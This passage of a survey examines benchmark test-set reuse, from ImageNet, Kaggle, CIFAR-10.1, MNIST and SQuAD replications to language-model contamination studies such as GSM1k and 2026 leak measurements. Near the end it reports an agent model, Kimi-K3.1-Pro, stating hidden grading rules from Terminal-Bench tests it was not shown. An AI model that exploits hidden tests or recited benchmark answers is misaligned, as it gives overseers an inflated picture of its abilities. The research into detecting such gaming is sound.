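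A real researcher starts with a good classifier, which rules out most classes for most images. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt gave their attack on the original ImageNet test set the same advantage by using a ResNet-50 that scored 75.1%. The table shows how much 5,200 queries raised that score.

| Use of the ResNet-50's predictions | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| As a starting guess for every image | 0.42 |
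| As above, but attacking only the 10,000 images where it is least confident | 1.44 |
| As above, but choosing only between its two highest-scoring classes | 3.0 |

Each restriction makes the problem easier to attack, and the strongest attack is close to the two-class case. Its 3.0 points are about as large as the remainder that overfitting would have to explain. But the attack took thousands of queries designed for the purpose, and a team trying to build a better classifier is unlikely to do anything similar by accident. Researchers have probably scored far more than 5,200 models on these images, though, so the attack doesn't give an upper limit on overfitting.

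Several of the proposed protections could have worked together. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour either the Ladder or a limited class of models, and Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of them. No one has measured how much each protection helped prevent overfitting to the ImageNet test set.

### Kaggle competitions

Any study that collects new photographs has trouble telling overfitting from a change in the images. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids most of this problem. Organisers shuffle the test data and split it into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for all of it without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. Because both parts come from the same source, a public score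 that is systematically higher than the private one suggests adaptive overfitting.

In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used these records to study 120 competitions that had at least 1,000 submissions and a common scoring rule. The group included all four people who built ImageNetV2. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. The table lists the four with the most submissions.

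| Competition | Submissions | Public test examples | Private test examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

The group first plotted the private score of every submission against its public score. If overfitting were pervasive, the plot would flatten out as public scores rose. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the fitted line was close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The exception was a competition on detecting surfaces with a robot. Its organisers confirmed that the way they split the data hadn't made the two parts comparable.

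Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so the group then repeated the comparison for the 10% with the highest public scores. In the voting and Cdiscount competitions, public and private scores still matched closely. In the Allstate competition, where accuracy was around 55%, public scores were about 1 point higher than private ones. In the speech competition, private scores were about 1 point higher, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

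The speech competition is a severe test because it received nearly eight submissions for every public test example. Worst-case theory gives no guarantee for that many adaptive queries, although no competitor saw all of the scores.

Two more competitions had large gaps among the leaders. One had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the test set was effectively tiny. The other had 90 public test examples. With so few examples, scores are noisy, and competitors can more easily work out which examples are public.

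Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. Large gaps were more common than chance would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions. Overfitting would produce this pattern, so there probably was some. But in a test set with 200,000 examples, even a gap of a fraction of a point is statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that each submission has its own random split, when all submissions actually share one. Excluding the unusual competitions, they estimate that the typical effect is less than 1 point of accuracy.

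This is the best direct evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm, though it doesn't apply perfectly to ImageNet. Kaggle competitions end, while researchers used the ImageNet images for years and built on each other's published designs. Unlike ImageNet researchers, Kaggle competitors know that a hidden score will decide the result, which presumably makes them more careful about trusting the public one. They could also adapt their models to the private examples, which they have without labels, but Roelofs and colleagues assume that this was rare.

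### Benchmarks with many scores

Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems treats rankings as the main product of benchmarks and describes a case where they stayed stable. Researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to resemble ImageNet only in size, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Designs that owed their rank to luck on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs would be unlikely to have kept it on ImageNot.

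Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so the training data may include the test questions or similar ones, which can raise a model's score without any reuse of the test set. Benchmarks for these models also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order at the top.

Many tasks also weaken the Ladder's protection, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026). The Ladder works because few submissions set a record. If a benchmark has several criteria and its users weight them differently, many more submissions are the best under some weighting, and each of them reveals something about the test data. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test set must grow with log k, where k is the number of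 submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a certain multiple of log k, the test set must grow with √k, as it must when every score is public.

They also attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attack, which resembles the one with coin flips, submits random "routers" that send each question to one of two language models, then combines the routers by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

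With feedback on records only, the 90th-percentile gap between the reused and held-out test data averaged 4.1 points across the benchmarks. With task scores, it averaged 8.4 points. The attacker's router ranked first on the reused data but not on the held-out data in 95% of trials with task scores and 49% of trials with feedback on records only.

ImageNet is closer to the safer case, because most papers compare models by a single number, top-1 accuracy. But the attack also succeeded about half the time with feedback only on records, so reacting only to records doesn't protect a benchmark against someone who tries to exploit it. Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary model development.

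## Fresh test sets for other benchmarks

The four Berkeley researchers first tried the experiment on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark than ImageNet. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new test set, now called CIFAR-10.1, and the 2019 paper added newer models. Other groups have since made fresh test sets for handwritten digits, reading comprehension, arithmetic and programming. Some of these allow a cleaner comparison than ImageNetV2 does, and the work on language models revealed a cause of lost accuracy that hardly affected ImageNet classifiers.

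### Making CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10, published in 2009, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. Training a network on it takes little compute, so researchers have probably tuned more models on its test set than on ImageNet's. Any damage from reusing a test set should therefore be visible in CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 is also easier to replicate. Its pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures found by typing about 75,000 WordNet nouns into search engines. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact duplicate in that collection, so the team could look up the keyword behind each one. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". The team took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and used them in the same proportions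 in the new test set.

Paid students had chosen the original CIFAR-10 pictures and researchers had checked them, so two members of the team took these roles. The first looked at the CIFAR-10 pictures for each keyword and picked similar ones from what remained in Tiny Images, about 9,000 in total. The second removed any that were unclear or broke the original labelling instructions. The team then sampled about 2,000 pictures and removed near-copies of each other and of CIFAR-10 images. They kept the set small so that they would not have to rely on difficult leftovers, and "alley cat" was the only keyword for which they had to go through every remaining picture. As with ImageNetV2, they ran no classifiers until they had finished collecting.

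### Scores on CIFAR-10.1

Every model lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy. The table shows some of the models from the 2019 paper, with accuracies in percent. Random features are a method that predates the success of neural networks.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop (points) | Rank, old and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 6, 5 |
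| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16, 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23, 24 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27, 27 |
| CudaConvNet (similar to AlexNet) | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30, 30 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31, 31 |

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test set. Of the 30 models in the 2018 paper, 23 moved by at most two places and none by more than four. Some movement was inevitable because the 15 best models had original scores within about two points of each other, and each new score is uncertain by more than one point.

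Recht and colleagues fitted this line, with accuracies in percent:

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

The slope's 95% interval is 1.63 to 1.76, so small gains on the old test set became larger gains on the new one. For example, training a Shake-Shake network with Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture, raised its score by 0.12 points on the old set and about 1.5 points on the new one.

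As on ImageNet, much of this steepness comes from measuring accuracy in percentage points. On the probit scale, a line through the table's best model and its random features model has a slope of 1.00. It predicts 85.7% for ResNet-110 and 90.2% for the Wide ResNet, each half a point above the measured score. So on this scale the new pictures seem to be harder by about the same amount for every model. If more accurate models had overfit more, that would have pushed the slope below 1 here too.

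In 2018 the team explained the line by dividing the pictures into easy and hard ones. They assumed that every classifier makes κ times as many errors on hard pictures as on easy ones, and that the new test set contains more hard pictures. This simple model implies that every classifier's error rate rises by the same factor. But in the table, the error rate of the random features model rises 1.9-fold (from 14.4% to 26.9%) and that of the best model 2.8-fold (from 1.6% to 4.5%). The 2019 paper instead uses the model of skill and difficulty, which allows the factor to differ between classifiers.

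### Testing the possible causes

Retraining networks on the small images also took little compute, so the team could check several explanations that would have needed much more compute to test on ImageNet.

They first looked at near-copies. About 800 of the original test pictures, or 8%, closely resemble other CIFAR-10 pictures, and most classifiers get 99% to 100% of these right. The new test set has no such pictures. If a network scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-copies, its accuracy x on the remaining pictures follows from

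$$0.93 = 0.92\,x + 0.08 \times 1$$

which gives 92.4%. The near-copies therefore explain about 0.6 points of a drop of 8.

Networks tuned to the old pictures might also have needed different settings for the new ones. The team tried 175 combinations of learning rate, dropout and weight decay on a VGG network and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the new test set. It raised accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Even that gain may be luck, because 85.8% is the best of 175 scores on only 2,000 pictures.

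Next, they added about half of the new pictures to the training data and tested a VGG network on the other half. It scored 85.1% and 85.4% in two runs, compared with 84.9% without the extra pictures. The original training data evidently wasn't missing something that the network could easily learn from a few examples. But 1,000 pictures are only 2% of the training data, so the experiment doesn't rule out a difference that takes more examples to learn.

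The team also trained networks to tell which test set a picture came from, using 1,600 pictures from each set for training and 400 from each for testing. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, with a confidence interval that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, a small difference between the sets could affect accuracy a lot. Suppose that 8 in every 100 new pictures are of a hard kind missing from the old set. They could lower a classifier's accuracy by 8 points, yet a network that recognised all of them and called every other picture "old" would be right only 54% of the time.

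On CIFAR-10, as on ImageNet, cross-validation didn't reproduce the accuracy drop. On held-out parts of the training data, three networks scored within 0.8 points of their original test accuracy, usually slightly above it. The new test set also had too few ships (8% instead of 10%), but correcting this raised the weaker models' accuracy by only about 0.3 points and didn't help the best model.

Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of pictures in each test set that the models found hardest, 500 from the old set and 115 from the new one, without knowing which set each came from. They averaged 77.2% on the old pictures and 78.0% on the new. Four did better on the old pictures and five on the new. Each person's score on the 115 new pictures is uncertain by 8 points or more, and the team calls the experiment preliminary. Because it covers only the hardest pictures, it is weak evidence on whether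 people would find the rest of the new set harder.

Most of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.1 remains after these checks. The steady slope and the cross-validation make overfitting an unlikely cause, which leaves the choices made by the two people who selected the images. CIFAR-10.1 has no crowd votes, so nobody can correct its scores the way Engstrom and colleagues corrected those on ImageNetV2.

### CIFAR-10.2

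In 2020, Lu and colleagues made a second replication of CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.2, also from Tiny Images. They followed the original process closely but used different annotators than CIFAR-10.1 had. In "Accuracy on the Line", Miller and colleagues attribute the shift in both replications to changes in how people filtered the pictures.

*Deephys* (2023), which describes a tool for inspecting what individual units in a network respond to, reports performance about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. The units responded to almost the same features in both sets, but CIFAR-10.2 had many more mislabelled and difficult pictures among those that the network confused. That fits the filtering explanation, but the evidence comes from looking at examples and doesn't show how much of the drop came from wrong labels and how much from hard pictures. Both replications also had to use the pictures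 in Tiny Images that CIFAR-10 had left out, so a second drop of similar size doesn't prove that annotators caused the first.

### The recovered MNIST digits

The cleanest way to test for overfitting on ImageNet would have been to keep half of the original test set hidden. MNIST, a 1994 benchmark of handwritten digits, had something close to that by accident, because its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the NIST handwriting archive that MNIST came from.

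The published recipe for MNIST is fairly precise about which digits to use but vague about how to crop, shrink and centre them. Yadav and Bottou guessed at the missing steps, compared their results with the surviving MNIST training images, and revised the code until the two matched closely. An early version contained an extra zero, a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed. To check the final version, they tested a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, on the official test digits and on their reconstruction of them. It misclassified 0.82% of the official digits and 0.81% of the reconstructed ones.

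They then tested a range of models on the recovered digits. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits | Rise (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Simple neural network (800 hidden units) | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
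| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Combination of three networks | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

All the models did slightly worse on the recovered digits. The difference is within the usual sampling error for most of them, but they were all tested on the same 10,000 official digits, so their sampling errors would be correlated. Among the ten models with listed error rates, only two pairs of neighbours swapped ranks, one of them VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

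Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use does make test sets less reliable, though far less than people had feared. Even their estimate may be too high. The nearest-neighbour method has little room to overfit, since the number of neighbours is essentially its only setting to tune, yet its error rate rose about as much as LeNet-5's. A slightly easy sample of 10,000 digits would explain that better. The official sample also wasn't quite random, since 48 US Census Bureau employees wrote half of it, in consecutive batches. Whatever the causes, 25 years of reuse accounts for a rise of at most about 0.4 points in these models' error rates.

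The paper also explains why rankings outlast scores. If two classifiers take the same test, the digits that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Let n₁₂ be the number of digits that only the first gets wrong, n₂₁ the number that only the second gets wrong, and n the size of the test set. The first classifier is worse, with 95% confidence, if

$$\frac{n_{12} - n_{21}}{n} \ge 1.7\,\frac{\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}}{n}$$

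Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The first misclassifies 40 digits that the second gets right, and the second misclassifies 10 that the first gets right. The difference of 30 errors exceeds the significance threshold of about 12. Yadav and Bottou calculate that this comparison would remain valid even if it were one of 4,545 made on the same test set. But after only 50 experiments, the interval around the first classifier's error rate is 2% ± 0.5 points, which is too wide to distinguish it from 1.7%. Both calculations assume that the comparisons were planned in advance, so neither guarantees valid results when researchers let earlier scores guide their choices.

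### Reading comprehension

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), from 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a span of text from the passage. A model's F1 score measures the word overlap between its answer and an accepted one, on a scale up to 100. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues collected four new test sets and ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on them.

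The researchers took the passages for the first new test set from 48 unused articles on the original list, using the text as it stood around June 2016. They had the original team's code and used the same instructions and crowdwork site. One worker wrote up to five questions about a paragraph, and at least two others answered them. For the other three sets, the researchers changed only the source of the text, to New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. For comparison, the graduate students and postdocs on the team answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 others.

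| New test set | Average drop, models (F1 points) | Average drop, people | Slope of new against old scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The Wikipedia set is the closest to ImageNetV2 in purpose, but its drop is much smaller. The models mostly kept their ranking. XLNet, the best model, stayed first, although a model in the middle fell from 62nd to 71st.

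The slope of 0.92 is in the direction overfitting predicts, since the best models lost more than the weakest. XLNet fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while an old baseline fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. But human scores fell by as much as XLNet's, and tuning on the old test set can't explain that drop. If the accepted answers to the new questions are slightly messier, the models closest to a perfect score would lose the most. Miller and colleagues see no evidence of adaptive overfitting, which is reasonable given the human scores, though those scores can't exclude an effect of a fraction of a point.

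Changing the source of the text lowered models' scores far more than any replication error did, but barely affected human scores. The models' scores on Reddit and Amazon text still correlated with their original scores, but less closely, and XLNet fell from first to fifth on Amazon. Differences in answer types, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained little of the drop.

Researchers had tuned heavily on SQuAD's public development set, while the leaderboard kept the official test set hidden. Scores on the two sets still matched for every model except three, which had trained on the development set.

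### When the questions are in the training data

Training on the answers was rare on SQuAD, but language models learn from much of the public web, so it can happen to them unintentionally. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can occur. A web crawl may copy the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Later training on sets of questions and answers may include similar questions, and some developers may add the test questions deliberately. Deleting exact matches leaves paraphrases and translations in the training data.

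This problem, usually called contamination, has probably become worse as models have grown. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), larger models memorise more text word for word, and people copy new benchmarks into other repositories and forums so quickly that developers struggle to keep them out of the next crawl. The paper cites an audit that found significant contamination for Llama 2, a 2023 model, in over 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

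ImageNet classifiers of the 2010s learned from a fixed list of labelled pictures, so researchers could search that list for copies of the test images. The main risk was that people would fit models to the test set indirectly, by choosing them by test score. A contaminated language model has learned from the test questions directly, and its developers may not know it. Both effects fall under the adaptivity gap, but they leave different kinds of evidence, and most of the studies below rely on that difference.

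In a controlled contamination experiment, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to nearly perfect.

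The group then reworded some problems while keeping the numbers, and changed the numbers in others while keeping the wording. In both cases, scores fell to at most 0.04%, the level of models that had never seen the test set. The models had memorised the text without learning to solve the problems. With 1,000 copies in the training data, raising the "temperature" from 0 to 1, which makes the model choose its words more randomly, also cut its score about 40-fold.

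These models had at most 344 million parameters, so they were far too small to solve competition problems without memorising them. The doses of test data were also large, since one hundred copies of the MATH test set come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training text. The experiment shows what pure memorisation looks like, but a capable model uses both memory and skill, so a fall in its score on reworded questions is harder to interpret.

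### GSM1k

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, and by mid-2024 the top models were scoring above 95% on it. GSM1k, a replacement with 1,205 new problems, is the best-known attempt to measure contamination with fresh questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI introduced it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

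People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote new ones that took that many steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team then removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, since models do worse with large numbers.

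People paid to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems weren't harder for humans. Other people tried to spot the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text older than GSM8K, also scored about the same on both sets. Testing these models could reveal whether the new problems are harder only for machines, but the models probably solved too few problems to reveal much.

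The largest drop was 8 points, and drops were concentrated in certain model families, with nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral doing worse on the new problems. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop, and the Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Harder problems would have lowered every family's scores, so this pattern suggests that some models had an advantage on the old problems.

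To find the source of that advantage, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, which should be higher if the model had seen them before. Models with larger drops in accuracy did tend to assign the problems a higher probability, but the relationship was weak (a rank statistic of 0.36, which the paper reports both as a correlation and as a squared correlation).

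Several models didn't fit this pattern. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra mathematical training, had one of the largest drops but assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had minimal drops, although their published training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers had also trained on problems written in the style of GSM8K, or had kept whichever version of a model scored best on it, which is ordinary test-set reuse.

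A contaminated model could still reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. A model that can solve a problem anyway gains little from having seen it, so a benchmark may show no drop because it has become too easy.

### Language-model benchmarks in 2026

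The benchmarks of 2026 are much harder than school arithmetic, and the evidence of leaks is more direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", in which test examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which developers aim at a benchmark by other means, such as training on similar examples. Benchleaking should let a model recite test questions, while benchmaxxing should produce high scores that fall when someone changes the tasks.

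To measure leaks, the group tested four openly available "base" models, which have completed the main phase of training on text but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question from each of 20 benchmarks, and let it keep writing after the answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out all of it, including the answer options and the reference answer, without having seen it in the input. The model's version could differ from the original only in case and spacing.

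Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo ("examble") in one of them. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 85.4% of OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA. The group then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong | Loss (points) |
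| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE went from first to last, whereas the order of the models hardly changed on ImageNetV2, MNIST or CIFAR-10.1. Reusing a test set tends to help all models a little, but the effect of contamination depends on what each developer trained its model on.

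The correction is too harsh in one way, since a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without remembering them. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.7, which surely understates its ability to program. It may also be too lenient, because a model can remember a question without reciting it when prompted this way. The order of the four models on entirely new questions is therefore still uncertain.

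The same group also tested models that work as agents, using MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark that alters 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. MaxxBench changes each task's requirements or starting code and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are similar in size to ImageNetV2's, and the two models kept their order. The group attributes the drops to overfitting to familiar tasks, which is plausible, but the alterations could also have made the tasks harder, and the comparison has no human baseline like GSM1k's to rule this out.

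Kimi-K3.1-Pro also behaved in ways that harder tasks can't explain. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which grades agents with hidden tests, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, the model included the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the task doesn't mention them. This case alone isn't conclusive, because many music textbooks give standard vocal ranges. But across 66 tasks, an automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's lists for 34, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. When solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated such rules in 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi-K3 in 1.

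The table lists the replications and the two language-model tests from 2026. Drops are in percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Benchmark | Drop | Ranks | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 3 to 15 | At most four places of movement among 30 models | Slightly harder pictures, probably from human selection |
| CIFAR-10.2 | About 10% | – | Different annotators, with more hard and mislabelled pictures |
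| MNIST, recovered digits | 0.1 to 0.4 | Two pairs of neighbours swapped among ten models | Slightly easier official sample, some reuse |
| SQuAD, new Wikipedia questions | 1.5 F1 points on average | Best model stayed first, some movement in the middle | Small differences in questions and answers |
| SQuAD, other kinds of text | 3.8 to 17.4 F1 points on average | Mostly held, with more exceptions | Change in the source of the text |
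| GSM1k | 0 to 8 | Varied by model family | Leaked questions, training on similar ones and choice of models by score |
| MaxxBench | 13.3 and 15.8 | Same order for the two models tested | Tuning to familiar tasks, possibly harder tasks |
| 20 benchmarks with leaked questions marked wrong | 1.3 to 16.6 | First model fell to last of four | Test questions in the training data |
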